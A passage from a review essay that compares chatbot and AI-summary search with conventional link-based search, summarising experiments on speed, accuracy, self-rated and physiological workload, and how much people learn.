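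Participants made about as many queries in total with the chatbot (7.4) as with search (8.1), but their chatbot prompts were on average about three times as long as their search queries, and four times as long on the fact-checking task. They had shifted some of their effort from searching to writing, or at least to copying and pasting.

Two later studies found effects in the same direction with other products. Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *A New Era of Online Search?*, tested a representative US sample of 1,526 people and found that they reached a decision faster with ChatGPT than with Google. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *How Users Interact with Generative Information Retrieval Systems*, compared Bing Chat with ordinary Bing on three types of task and found that Bing Chat reduced search effort. According to a summary by Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision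 to Verify*, the study used 24 tasks, and Bing Chat reduced both clicks and time. Bing Chat wrote its answers from web pages and cited them, so the saving is not limited to chatbots that answer from memory.

*Evolving Paradigms in Task-Based Search and Learning* (2025), a smaller, exploratory study, covers work closer to what the Xerox team found so slow. Participants each tried open-ended tasks with both Bing and Copilot, Microsoft's successor to Bing Chat. With Copilot, they spent a smaller share of their time browsing and looked at fewer documents. One participant complained about having to consolidate the results themselves with Bing: "I need to open each link, select and synthesize useful points".

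### Correct answers

On the first four car comparisons, people chose correctly 95% of the time with the GPT-3.5 tool and 92% of the time with links, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had picked the fifth comparison because GPT-3.5 tended to get it wrong, often giving the cargo space of a 2020 Toyota 4Runner with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On that comparison, 47% of people using the tool chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using links.

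The details of who got it right are more worrying than the average. Of the 51 people using the tool, 30 asked only one question. For 23 of them the reply was wrong, and all 23 chose the wrong car. Most had simply pasted in the question from the instructions, whereas the seven who got a correct reply had tended to reword it. The 11 people who made four or more queries all got accurate replies and all chose correctly. Nobody who received a wrong answer went back and asked again. In other words, the people who succeeded did not catch the error, because their wording had happened to avoid it. The group as a whole rated the tool's results as no less reliable than link users rated theirs. (In a follow-up experiment, highlighting doubtful numbers in colour roughly doubled accuracy on a similar task.)

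The 47% comes from one question chosen to make the model fail, so the practical risk depends on how common such questions are. Suppose one comparison in ten is like the 4Runner one and the two tools are equally accurate on the rest. The GPT-3.5 tool would then cause about one extra wrong choice in every 22 rounds, while saving about 39 minutes over those rounds. If only one comparison in a hundred is like the 4Runner one, the tool would save about six and a half hours for each extra wrong choice. Either trade-off should suit a person settling a friendly argument, but a business that buys the wrong delivery van could lose far more than six hours.

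In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the two groups had nearly the same average score, 8.6 out of 10 with the chatbot and 8.8 with search, but they differed widely on two tasks, in opposite directions. Every chatbot user got full marks on the astronaut question, while search users averaged 8.2 because some picked the wrong name from the page. On the fact-check, chatbot users averaged 5.8 and search users 8.4.

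One of the statements to check gave the dates of the Copenhagen summit as 7 to 15 December, when it ended on the 18th. GPT-3.5 gave the right dates when the researchers asked when the conference took place, but when they asked whether the statement was true, which is the most natural way to check a claim, it answered yes. About 71% of the chatbot users marked the false statement as true.

On the flight task, both groups scored close to full marks under the researchers' main rule, which accepted any working flight-booking site. Under a stricter rule that the link must lead to flights between the two cities, chatbot users scored 5.0 and search users 8.9. The chatbot had mostly supplied homepages, so a real traveller would have to spend some of the saved time typing the cities into each site.

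Kaiser and colleagues found the largest advantage for chat. Their participants had to pick the best of three smartphones or three theme parks according to set criteria, and could visit other websites whichever tool they started with. *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making*, the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions' summary of the study, counts 1,503 people in the final analysis. It reports that on theme parks, where the relevant facts were harder to find, 59% of ChatGPT users chose correctly, compared with 39% of Google users. Guessing would be right a third of the time, so Google users did only slightly better than that.

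Only 12% of the ChatGPT users in that experiment visited an outside website, compared with 73% of the Google users. The ChatGPT users did better despite reading less, but about four in ten of those choosing a theme park were still wrong, and few had opened a page where they might have found the mistake. Liang and colleagues, by contrast, found no difference in how well people did with Bing Chat and Bing, although people felt more successful with Bing Chat.

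A false overview can make people less likely to answer correctly, even when the links are still on the page. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) gave 261 people a yes-or-no medical question, such as whether traction helps with low back pain. Some participants saw a page of ten links. Others saw the same kind of page with an overview on top, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been instructed to give the wrong answer. With links alone, 66% answered correctly, compared with 43% with the false overview. The two groups were equally confident. People shown the overview were also less likely to open at least one result (64% compared with 85%).

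The researchers planted the error, so their result is about trust, not how often Gemini is wrong. The links were also a biased baseline, since snippets that supported only "yes" were about twice as common as those that supported only "no", even though the right answer to two of the three questions was no. This may explain why a third of the people with links alone got it wrong.

Researchers now have to work harder to find such errors. Yazan and colleagues wanted to use questions from a public collection where users had rated two chatbots' answers as bad, but newer models answered most of them correctly. They kept one question and wrote five new ones with traps, such as the difference between a country and a territory. People in the 2026 medical experiment still accepted a prominent wrong answer, much as people had in 2023.

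### An experiment in which chat was slower

Of these experiments, the one with the newest models had the least favourable result for chat. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked 362 residents of New York and New Jersey to choose a live event from a catalogue of about 4,000, all taken from Ticketmaster. One participant in 20 would receive either a ticket to the chosen event or money, which gave participants a reason to choose something they would enjoy. The researchers registered their hypotheses and sample sizes before collecting the data.

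One group had menus for the date and type of event, plus a simple text box. A second had only a chat window, which answered typed requests with a short reply containing a list of matching events. A third had both. Searching took 3.6 minutes on average with chat alone, 2.8 with menus and 2.9 with both. People who had only chat were also less satisfied with the event they chose, rating it 5.3 out of 7, compared with 5.9 for menus and 6.0 for both.

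The researchers also measured how much money people would accept in place of the ticket. The average was $25 with chat alone, $28 with menus alone and $30 with both. Only the difference between chat alone and both was statistically reliable, so the evidence that chat alone led to worse choices than menus alone is weaker than the evidence that chat took longer.

Allu and Kagan used the search records to work out what had gone wrong. Without a menu, people had to guess what was in the catalogue, and they often searched too narrowly or asked for types of event it did not contain. Writing prompts and waiting for replies also took effort, and people then often took one of the first suggestions instead of looking through the list. The loss came mainly from people browsing with nothing specific in mind. Those looking for a specific artist, venue or team valued their choices just as highly with chat.

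This counts against the idea that conversation helps most when a need is vague. But under Radlinski and Craswell's framework, a system must also make clear what it can and cannot do, and an empty chat box gave people almost no information about the catalogue. A chatbot that began by listing the kinds of event on offer might have done better.

The result is also hard to apply to the web. Ticketmaster's events are labelled by date, venue and type, so menus work well. Web pages about heat pumps, for example, are not sorted by the age of the owner's radiators. And the chat tool returned a list that people still had to examine, so it could not spare them the work of reading and combining results, as an integrated answer does.

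Allu and Kagan found no difference between GPT-4.1-mini, an older and cheaper model, and the newer GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and they advise platforms to spend money on the interface instead of on better models. Their experiment is a weak test of that advice because all three models received the same events from the same retrieval system and differed only in how they worded the reply. A stronger model might have made a difference if it could have run its own searches and suggested something else when they returned nothing.

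### People with both tools

Most people outside a laboratory can use chat and links together. In a December 2023 revision of their paper, Xu and colleagues added a second experiment in which participants had both tools. Their results fell between those of people who had only one. They often picked the tool that suited the task, but having a search engine available did not give them the combined advantages of both.

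In two studies, students who used both a chatbot and a search engine were the most accurate but also the slowest. In *Rethinking Search* (2025), students solving academic problems took about 19 minutes with GPT alone, 24 with Google alone and 30 with both. In *Search in Transition* (2026), which used English-language test problems, the corresponding times were 24, 31 and 35 minutes.

These studies are weaker evidence than the randomised experiments if the students chose how to work, because careful students may both take longer and use more tools. The times still make sense, because a person who asks a chatbot and then searches to check the answer does most of the job twice. In Allu and Kagan's experiment, having both tools added almost no time, probably because people could ignore the chat window whenever the menus were enough.

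### Why the results differ

The table compares the chat tool with the conventional one. For Bink and colleagues, "chat" means the page with the false overview, and for Allu and Kagan it means chat without menus.

| Study | Sample | Model or product | Task | Time: chat v conventional | Accuracy: chat v conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues | 90 people | GPT-3.5 (2023) | Choose between two cars | 1.6 v 3.4 min per choice | 95% v 92%, but 47% v 93% where the model tended to err |
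| Xu and colleagues | 95 people | GPT-3.5 (2023) | Look-up, flight websites, fact-check | 11.4 v 18.8 min in total | 8.6 v 8.8 out of 10 |
| Kaiser and colleagues | 1,526 people | ChatGPT (published 2025) | Choose one of three phones or theme parks | Chat faster | 59% v 39% on theme parks |
| Liang and colleagues | 24 tasks | Bing Chat (published 2025) | Three types of search | Chat faster | No difference |
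| Bink and colleagues | 261 people | Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to be wrong (published 2026) | Yes-or-no medical question | – | 43% v 66% |
| Allu and Kagan | 362 people | GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 (2026) | Choose a live event | 3.6 v 2.8 min | No right answer |

Chat may be faster when people can write down the whole question before they start, which would explain the differences in time. In the car experiment, they could copy the question from the instructions, and in the theme-park experiment, the researchers supplied the criteria. The people choosing an event had to work out what they wanted, and seeing the options on a menu helped them. *Evolving Paradigms in Task-Based Search and Learning* suggests a limit to this explanation, because its participants found Copilot helpful for starting on unfamiliar subjects. However, they wanted an overview, and a written summary is better for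 that than for finding a concert someone will enjoy.

Accuracy depends on the quality of the information each tool provides, since most chat users did not look beyond the reply. Car measurements are easy to look up, so link users were right more than 90% of the time and GPT-3.5 had little room to improve. Facts about theme parks were harder to find, and there ChatGPT had a clear advantage. Chat did worst where the model repeated a false statement or gave a wrong figure. Accuracy may therefore depend less on the number of sources a question needs, which mattered so much in the cost models, than on whether the model has the right facts.

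This comparison across studies is only suggestive, because the models, years and participants also differ. Xu and colleagues provide better evidence because they gave the same people three tasks with the same tool. Chat did better on one task and worse on another. Allu and Kagan also compared browsing with looking for a known event within a single experiment, but participants decided for themselves which of the two they were doing.

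### The limits of short paid tasks

Most of these participants had little to lose by being wrong. Spatharioti and colleagues paid everyone $4, with no bonus for correct choices, so those who finished faster earned more per hour. Under the cost model's assumptions, such a person should never check anything. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how readily people accept a wrong answer when they are spending their own money. However, participants needed 2,500 approved jobs and a 99% approval rate to take part, which gave them some reason to be careful. Allu and Kagan's participants did not examine the chat results thoroughly even with real stakes.

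The researchers had also done much of the filtering in advance by giving participants two cars and a formula. A real buyer has to cut dozens of models down to a few and decide whether cargo space matters more than price or reliability. Chat might save far more time there than in the experiment, or it might leave out the best car without the buyer knowing. Researchers can't detect that omission with a task that has one right answer, nor can they give credit to someone who reads around and discovers that they need a different kind of vehicle.

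Practice also complicates the results. In the car experiment, both groups were slowest in the first round, when they were still learning the task and the tool. In 2023 most people had used search engines for years and chatbots for months at most. Many now have years of experience with both, and they may write better prompts, have learned which answers to doubt, or have stopped questioning the answers.

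The largest gap in the evidence is how long people take to check answers. The GPT-3.5 car tool gave no sources, and Xu and colleagues forbade their participants to use any other tool, so both experiments mainly timed unchecked answers. To confirm all four car measurements, a participant would have had to do most of the 3.4-minute link search on top of the 1.6 minutes with the chatbot, and would have finished later than someone who used links from the start. Answers that link to the exact source should make checking faster. None of the six experiments in the table measures by how much, because none compares a 2026 model that searches the web with an ordinary list of web links and times people until they have confirmed the answer.

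## Questionnaire, eye-tracking and brain measures of mental workload

People may finish a search sooner with a chatbot but concentrate harder while doing it, as they word a long prompt and judge whether to believe the reply. Researchers have therefore asked people how demanding their searches felt, and have measured their pupils, gaze and brain activity. In most of these studies, people rated chat as less demanding, but the differences were often small, and the eye and brain measures rarely confirmed them.

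### Prototypes before 2023

Researchers compared the workload of conversational and ordinary search before ChatGPT existed. Some of their systems followed hand-written rules, and in others a hidden person typed the replies. Kaushik and Jones (2021), in *A Conceptual Framework for Implicit Evaluation of Conversational Search Interfaces*, noted that most evaluations of such systems used only NASA-TLX, a usability questionnaire or both. They wanted researchers to also measure what people had learned, for instance by asking them to write a summary of the topic before and after searching.

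Yang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people reported less load with a conversational interface than with a standard one. Both interfaces searched the same knowledge base, so better material cannot explain the difference. Marois, Lavallée and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Engaging With AI*, cite a 2021 study by Schmidhuber and colleagues in a realistic business environment, where people with a chatbot reported lower load on NASA-TLX and were more productive than people without one. However, these prototypes mainly made it easier to ask for information, so the studies are weak evidence about the effort of combining sources, a task language models have since taken over.

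### A chatbot in place of Google

In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) separated effort from time by having every participant research the same question for exactly 20 minutes. In April and May 2023, 91 students at a German university helped a fictional friend, Paul, decide whether to use sunscreen containing mineral nanoparticles. Paul liked the strong protection but worried about health risks. The researchers randomly assigned 47 students to Google and 44 to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Afterwards, the students rated how demanding the research had been, then wrote Paul a recommendation with reasons, without looking at any notes.

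The questionnaire covered the three kinds of load in cognitive load theory, each on a scale from 1 to 7. ChatGPT users reported less of all three than Google users. Extraneous load, which comes from how a tool presents information, averaged 3.0 with ChatGPT and 4.0 with Google. Intrinsic load, which comes from the subject itself, averaged 3.2 and 4.4. The largest gap was in germane load, the effort of building an understanding, which averaged 3.1 with ChatGPT and 4.8 with Google.

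ChatGPT users also justified their advice less well. The researchers counted how many of seven relevant points each student made, for example that sprays are riskier because people may inhale the particles. Google users averaged 1.9 points and ChatGPT users 1.2. The score measures breadth more than correctness, since one of the seven points is that the risks are low and another is that they are high or uncertain. The two groups gave similar advice, with 28 of the 44 ChatGPT users and 24 of the 47 Google users in favour of the sunscreen.

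Stadler and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT users justified their advice less well because they had put in less germane effort. In an exploratory analysis, they estimated the tool's direct effect at 0.19 and its effect through germane load at 0.15. They call this full mediation because the direct effect was not statistically significant, but germane load accounts for less than half of the estimated total. The rest may simply reflect gaps in the tool's answers. GPT-3.5 answered from memory, and if its replies never mentioned sprays, its users had little chance of mentioning them to Paul.

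It is also doubtful that the questionnaire measured three separate kinds of load. Intrinsic load should depend on the subject and on what people already know. The two groups had the same subject and similar prior knowledge, yet their ratings of intrinsic load differed by more than a point. Perhaps ChatGPT gave a simpler account of nanoparticles, or perhaps students answered every question according to how hard they had worked overall. The second explanation would also account for why students who reported more extraneous load tended to write better justifications. If that load were pure waste, it should not have helped them. Part of this link, however, reflects the difference between the two groups.

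The fixed 20 minutes also make the lower ratings hard to interpret. The researchers acknowledge that ChatGPT users may have needed much less time but had to carry on anyway. Their low ratings could reflect 20 minutes of easier work, or 10 minutes of ordinary work followed by 10 minutes of very little.

Marois and colleagues analysed data from 56 people, recruited mainly at a university in Quebec, who each answered 12 questions in 75 to 100 words. One question was about the main environmental challenges for sea turtles. Some participants used Google with AI Overviews switched off, and others used a chatbot built on Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. Participants could finish when they were ready, and those using the chatbot could also check its answers on the web.

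After each question, people rated their effort out of 5, averaging 2.2 with the chatbot and 2.8 with Google. At the end, they rated mental demand out of 10, averaging 4.4 with the chatbot and 5.7 with Google. Both differences were statistically significant, but the evidence for the second is weak. In the researchers' Bayesian analysis, the mental demand ratings were only 1.6 times as likely if the tools differed as if they did not, compared with 3.5 times for the effort ratings. Ratings of time pressure did not differ reliably, and neither did a second rating of effort given at the end.

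Unlike Stadler and colleagues, Marois and colleagues found that the lower load with the chatbot did not come with poorer answers. Answers contained about the same share of the expected points with the chatbot (54%) as with Google (53%). This makes it more likely that the chatbot removed some unnecessary effort. But the questions asked for facts and explanations, whereas Paul needed someone to weigh competing claims. Participants also did little writing for many of their answers, pasting the whole answer from elsewhere 58% of the time with the chatbot and 49% with Google.

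### Single facts and open-ended questions

The cost models predicted that chat would save a lot of effort on questions that need several sources and almost none on single facts. In *From Queries to Prompts*, Zubair, Alhassan and Bello (2025) gave both kinds of task to 24 students and staff in north-west England. The fact-finding tasks were to name Lisbon's oldest bookshop and the least populated island in the Caribbean. In the open-ended tasks, which the paper calls browsing, participants gathered advice on training for a first marathon and on starting a fruit and vegetable garden. Each person used Microsoft's Copilot for one task of each kind and Google for the other.

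According to the paper's abstract, generative tools imposed a higher load during fact-finding and a lower load during browsing. The average raw NASA-TLX scores, out of 100, were consistent with this, at 19.5 with Copilot and 12.9 with Google for fact-finding, and 36.0 with Copilot and 43.8 with Google for browsing. But the analysis covered only 22 people, and the researchers treated neither difference as statistically significant (p = .12 for fact-finding and .05 for browsing).

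Of the six NASA-TLX scales, only frustration differed reliably, and only on fact-finding tasks, where it was higher with Copilot. Six scales and two kinds of task make 12 comparisons. If these were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one significant result by luck. The researchers also tested each kind of task separately and did not test whether the tool's effect differed between them, which they would need to do to show a reversal.

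Task order is another possible explanation. Everyone did the fact-finding tasks before the browsing tasks, and only four participants used generative tools daily. Some may have been frustrated during the fact-finding tasks because they were still getting used to Copilot.

The experiment's results went in the direction the cost models predict, but the effects were much smaller. Copilot users took about 10 seconds longer to find a fact (64 seconds compared with 54) and 23 seconds less to browse (204 compared with 227), and neither difference was reliable. The invented figures in the cost comparison implied that chat would cut the time for a question with several sources by three quarters, but the reduction in the experiment was 10%. One likely reason is that participants decided for themselves when they knew enough about marathons. People with Copilot may have used the time they saved to find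 out more, as the Xerox designers did.

The interviews showed that looking up a single fact with chat took more effort than the models predicted. The predictions were based on a one-line reply to a factual question, but participants complained that generative tools buried quick facts in unnecessary context. They also found the tools slow, "painstakingly so" according to one participant. Designers can fix both problems, so chat's disadvantage on single facts may already be smaller in newer products.

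### Summaries above a list of links

An AI Overview or similar summary leaves the ranked results in place, so it reduces total work only if it spares people some other reading or searching. Schott and colleagues tested this in September 2025 with 30 social scientists and social science students. Each participant had ten minutes to search for papers and datasets with a GPT-4o mini summary and ten minutes to search without one.

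Total workload averaged 23.7 with the summary and 28.9 without it, not a significant difference (p = .121). The 95% confidence interval runs from 12 points lower with the summary to 1.5 points higher, so the true effect could be a useful reduction or nothing. By a standard calculation, an experiment of this design would need around 95 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this size.

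Mental demand and frustration were each about 10 points lower with the summary (p = .040 and p = .068, respectively). Together these two scales account for more than 60% of the difference in the total. But the researchers had planned to test only the total, and they describe the separate scales as exploratory. Neither difference would be significant after a strict correction for testing six scales, which requires a p-value below about .008. The comparison was also noisy, because each person searched for a familiar topic with one interface and an assigned topic with the other.

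A large effect would have been surprising, because participants expanded the summary only about once per task on average, and one never noticed it. Participants opened an average of 3.8 results with the summary and 4.7 without it, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Half preferred the version with summaries, eight preferred the version without, and seven had no preference. One participant who liked having a starting point still said that the summary "didn't decrease my job at all".

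Rolon-Merette, Yuzan Guo and colleagues (2025) tested AI Overviews on Google itself in *Generative AI Summaries Do Not Increase User Engagement*. Participants at HEC Montréal, a business school, searched for information and for a product to buy, with and without an overview. The overviews drew people's eyes, but Schott and colleagues report that they had no effect on mental load, which the Montréal team measured from pupil size. Members of the team add, in an account republished by Stuff (2025), that people clicked on links about as often and were about as satisfied either way. If people read the overview and then used the links much as before, there is no reason to expect their load to fall.

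But pupil size may not be sensitive enough to show a reduction in effort. In *An Eye Tracking Study* (2026), Allawati, McKay and colleagues had 36 people in Melbourne carry out ten search tasks on copies of Google pages, each with an overview above ten links. People looked at the overview for an average of 27 seconds and at the links for 15, even though the links contained nearly three times as many words. Their pupils were almost the same size for both. Pupil size also did not differ between the researchers' three levels of task complexity, which ranged from retrieving facts to analysing information. The levels may not have matched how hard people found the tasks. If they did, pupil size did not reflect differences in difficulty that should have been easier to detect than the effect of a summary. And because every page had an overview, the experiment cannot show whether overviews reduce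 effort.

Zubair and colleagues' data raise the same doubt. Participants rated browsing as far more demanding than fact-finding with both tools, yet their pupils were slightly smaller during browsing (2.58 to 2.60 mm, versus 2.61 to 2.62 mm). Browsing always came second, and pupils tend to shrink as people tire, which may have hidden the effect of the harder task. Finding no difference in pupil size is therefore weak evidence that a tool saves no effort.

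### Brain activity during essay writing

The best-known study of this kind is about writing more than searching. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people, mostly students at universities around Boston, as they wrote essays on topics from the SAT, an American college admission test. According to The Decoder, one group used GPT-4o, another used search engines without AI-generated answers, and a third had no tool. Each group had 18 people and worked under the same condition for three sessions. In a fourth session, 18 participants from the GPT-4o and no-tool groups swapped conditions.

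The researchers used electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, to estimate how much activity at one electrode influenced activity at another in several frequency bands. They call this influence connectivity. Overall, it was strongest in people who used no tool, weaker in those who used a search engine and weakest in those who used the chatbot.

The people with no tool did no searching but had the strongest connectivity, so connectivity in this experiment cannot be a measure of search effort. The recordings cover all the work of writing an essay, including remembering ideas, choosing an argument and composing sentences. A chatbot can compose the sentences but a search engine can't, and by the third session the chatbot users were mostly copying and pasting. The difference between the chatbot and search groups therefore combines the effort of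 finding and combining information with the effort of writing, which a householder looking up heat pumps would not need to do. The two kinds of effort cannot be separated in this experiment.

Weaker connectivity does not always mean less thought. Kosmyna and colleagues attribute a fall in connectivity in the third session to participants' brains becoming more efficient as they got used to the setup. In a published critique, *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) add that connectivity may vary with changes in strategy, shifts of attention or lower motivation.

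They also object to the statistics. By their calculation, the study needed about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, which is a strict standard. With the more usual 80%, the same calculation gives about 100 people, still nearly twice as many as took part. The paper describes running up to 1,000 statistical tests but does not make clear how it corrected for so many. It also counts a connection as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer significant connections did not necessarily have weaker activity overall.

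The ranking of the three groups was less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. Stanković and colleagues point out that chatbot users had stronger connectivity than search users in some frequency bands and, in one band, more significant connections than people with no tool. They also found reporting errors, including a chart of a group that switched from no tool to a search engine, although the study design included no such group.

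These objections raise doubts about the size and pattern of the difference between writing with a chatbot and writing unaided. They do not show that writing with a chatbot takes as much thought, which would be surprising. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* also reports that scientists warned against reading too much into such a small experiment.

### Agreement between the measures, and work they miss

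The table shows average ratings from the four studies that compared self-rated load. Higher numbers mean more load. In the study by Schott and colleagues, "chat" means a results page with a summary.

| Study | People analysed | Rating | Chat | Links only | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stadler and colleagues | 91 | Germane load, 1 to 7 | 3.1 | 4.8 | Yes |
| Marois and colleagues | 56 | Mental demand, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | Yes |
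| Zubair and colleagues, browsing | 22 | NASA-TLX, out of 100 | 36.0 | 43.8 | No |
| Zubair and colleagues, fact-finding | 22 | NASA-TLX, out of 100 | 19.5 | 12.9 | No |
| Schott and colleagues | 30 | NASA-TLX, out of 100 | 23.7 | 28.9 | No |

Chat had the lower average workload on every task except finding single facts, as the cost models predicted. The only statistically significant differences in the table came from the two largest experiments, both of which compared a chatbot with Google. Zubair and colleagues made the same kind of comparison, but with only 22 people they could easily have missed a real difference. Schott and colleagues also had few participants, and they tested a summary above a list of results, which still leaves users most of the work.

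The four studies analysed data from 199 people in total, fewer than took part in the medical experiment by Bink and colleagues. Nearly all were students, university staff or other researchers, who read quickly and have years of practice with search engines. People who read slowly or struggle to judge websites might save more effort with chat, but they might also find it harder to notice wrong answers. The studies also do not cover current products well, since the two with significant results used GPT-3.5 and a small model.

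A more basic problem is that people can rate only the work they did. The students in the sunscreen experiment rated their load before they wrote to Paul. A student who accepted ChatGPT's first reply could honestly report an easy 20 minutes, then find while writing that they could give few reasons. They would have given the same low rating if the reply had contained everything Paul needed to know.

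In the experiment by Marois and colleagues, 17 of the 27 chatbot users checked at least one answer on the web. On average, people checked answers to 4.2 of the 12 questions, so their workload ratings mostly describe the effort of using unchecked answers. Skipping those checks seems to have done little harm, since both groups' answers were about equally complete. But the ratings would be a poor guide to the workload of anyone who has to confirm every claim. Eight of the 33 people who answered written questions for Allawati and colleagues mentioned the need to check AI summaries, and watching for errors also takes effort.

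A fairer comparison would have both groups confirm the same set of claims before rating their effort. Replacing questionnaires with eye-trackers or EEG would not solve the problem, because a page that someone never opens does not affect their pupils or brain activity.

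## Experiments on learning and on the range of views people meet

Making search easier may reduce how much people learn about a subject, because choosing and combining sources can be how they learn. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants an answer, provided the answer is right. Researchers have tested the effect on learning mainly by asking people to look into a topic with either chat-style or conventional search and then write about it.

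### Finding an answer and learning a subject

Learning a subject means being able to explain it later, or deal with a related question, without going back to the source. Finding an answer only requires being able to act on it with the source still in front of you. The householder might find that a heat pump would cost slightly less to run than the boiler. If they also learned why the result depends on the pump's efficiency, and why old radiators lower that efficiency, they could judge an installer's claim a month later without asking a chatbot again.

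Most of the experiments on time and accuracy tested whether people could find answers. People who compared the cargo space of two cars, for example, did not have to remember the figures the next day.

Classroom scores can have the same limitation. In *Communication-Based Teaching on Childhood Obesity and the Planetary Health Diet* (2026), groups on 13 medical education courses answered questions using one source each. The ChatGPT groups earned 107 points for agreement with a model solution, the Google groups 97 and the groups with preselected scientific papers 60. The ChatGPT and Google groups also gave the same number of additional correct facts, 262. These scores show how easily students could get answers from each source, so they are poor grounds for concluding that students learn least by reading scientific papers.

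### Advice written after a search

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence on learning, with seven experiments and 10,462 participants in total. Melumad and Yun theorise that people learn less deeply from an integrated answer, even when the facts are the same, because it leaves them less to discover and combine for themselves.

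*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first four experiments. In the first, 1,104 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants, imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden. They researched how to do this with either Google or ChatGPT, then wrote the friend advice.

Melumad and Yun judged depth partly by what participants reported, such as how many new things they had learned and how much thought they had put into their advice. They judged originality by analysing the texts, including how much each person's advice resembled the others'. Across the experiments, people who read AI summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. Their advice was shorter and more alike from one person to the next, and they felt less ownership of it.

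According to infoDOCKET (2025), 1,501 other people, who did not know which tool each writer had used, rated the advice written after AI searches as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. These ratings are stronger evidence than the writers' own reports, because writers who had put in little effort might have assumed they had learned little.

The first result might have arisen because ChatGPT and Google can supply different facts. Melumad and Yun removed that difference in their second experiment by showing all 1,979 participants the same information after each had typed a single query. Participants saw it either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary, and the summary still led to shallower knowledge. Of all the comparisons, this one comes closest to isolating synthesis as the cause. Yun told NMSU, New Mexico State University's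 news site, that traditional search makes people "pose queries, compare sources and synthesize". Everyone in the second experiment posed one query, so the difference in knowledge must have come from what people did with the results.

The third experiment compared Google's ordinary links with its AI Overview for advice on leading a healthier life. Because both groups used Google, different expectations of ChatGPT and Google are less likely to explain the results. But an overview may contain different facts from the pages people choose to open, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of synthesis as well as the second experiment did.

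In another experiment, with roughly 800 people, Melumad and Yun used a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources. People who used it still gained shallower knowledge than those who used web search, but Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow* reports that only about one in four clicked a link. Reading the linked pages might still prevent this loss of depth. Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University who commented on the research, thinks that following links or checking facts would bring some of the benefits of ordinary search.

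Even the second experiment does not show whether people who read summaries learned less because they did not combine sources or because they stopped reading sooner. Stadler and colleagues ruled out the second explanation in their study by giving everyone 20 minutes. Their ChatGPT users still justified their advice less well, but the two tools supplied different facts. A firmer test would give both groups the same facts and the same amount of time.

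Large experiments can detect very small differences, so a statistically significant result in one is good evidence that people lost something, but not that they lost much. By a standard calculation, an experiment with 1,979 people in two equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference so small that a random member of the better group would outscore a random member of the other only 54% of the time.

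The task also limits what these results can show about learning. Melumad and Yun suggest that AI summaries may be less useful for procedural knowledge, or knowing how to do things. But the gardening experiment ended with participants writing advice, so it did not test whether those who used Google would grow better vegetables. Original advice is also not always better, since everyone in the same town who asks when to plant tomatoes should get roughly the same answer. Hedrih adds that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, although later experiments found the same pattern with topics that mattered personally to participants.

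### A newer experiment that found no loss

In *Search or Chat?*, Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and their colleagues (2026) expected chatbot users to learn less than search engine users, but did not find this. They randomly assigned 194 people to use either a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini or a search engine that returned links. Each person researched one of four debated claims, for example that students should have to wear school uniforms. Before and after the search, participants listed arguments for and against the claim and explained their own position.

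The researchers counted the new arguments people gave after the search. They also scored each explanation from 0 to 4, with up to two points for coherence and two for the perspectives it mentioned. Neither measure differed significantly between the groups.

This does not rule out a loss like the one Melumad and Yun found. By the same standard calculation, a study of 194 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if a randomly chosen search user would outscore a randomly chosen chatbot user at least about 61% of the time, so it could easily have missed a smaller loss. The topics, such as school uniforms, were also familiar. Many adults have heard the main arguments, so neither tool had much to teach them. The researchers recommend testing newer and more complex debates.

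The count of new arguments is also a rough measure of learning. The researchers had planned to compare the number of arguments people gave before and after, but most people did not repeat their earlier ones, so the researchers counted only new ones. Someone who already knew an argument but left it out at first would get credit for learning it.

Time spent may explain part of the result. Chatbot users in this study spent longer with their tool than search users did, whereas summary readers in Melumad and Yun's earlier experiments spent less time learning. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen cite research on ordinary search that links learning to the effort people put into browsing pages. If time is what matters, a chatbot might harm learning mainly when people use it to finish early. This is a guess, since the two sets of experiments also used different models and topics.

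### AI summaries compared with people's own notes

Chatbots usually take over both filtering and consolidation, so it is hard to tell which task people learn from. Momeni and Hoeber (2026), in *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring*, left the filtering to users and varied who did most of the consolidation. Their 36 participants, all computer science students at the University of Regina in Canada, researched security problems in internet routing, the process that directs data between networks. None had taken a course on the topic.

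All the students searched a university library and Wikipedia through one interface and saved the results they wanted. GPT-4o mini sorted the saved results into topics. Half the students then wrote their own notes under each topic. The other half got bullet-point summaries of their saved results, with citations, from GPT-4o mini. These students could edit the bullets, reorganise the material to get a new summary, or run a checker that compared each bullet with its source.

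The first session allowed 10 minutes for searching and 5 for organising. A week later the students came back, continued until they thought they had enough, and wrote down what they had learned in their own words. Two raters counted the accurate concepts in each text and the explicit connections between them. For instance, describing route hijacking would count as a concept, and explaining how a particular safeguard prevents it would count as a connection.

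| Average in the second session | Own notes | AI summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the first new query | 95 s | 55 s |
| Share of saved results that were relevant | 74% | 83% |
| Concepts in the final text | 8.1 | 10.6 |
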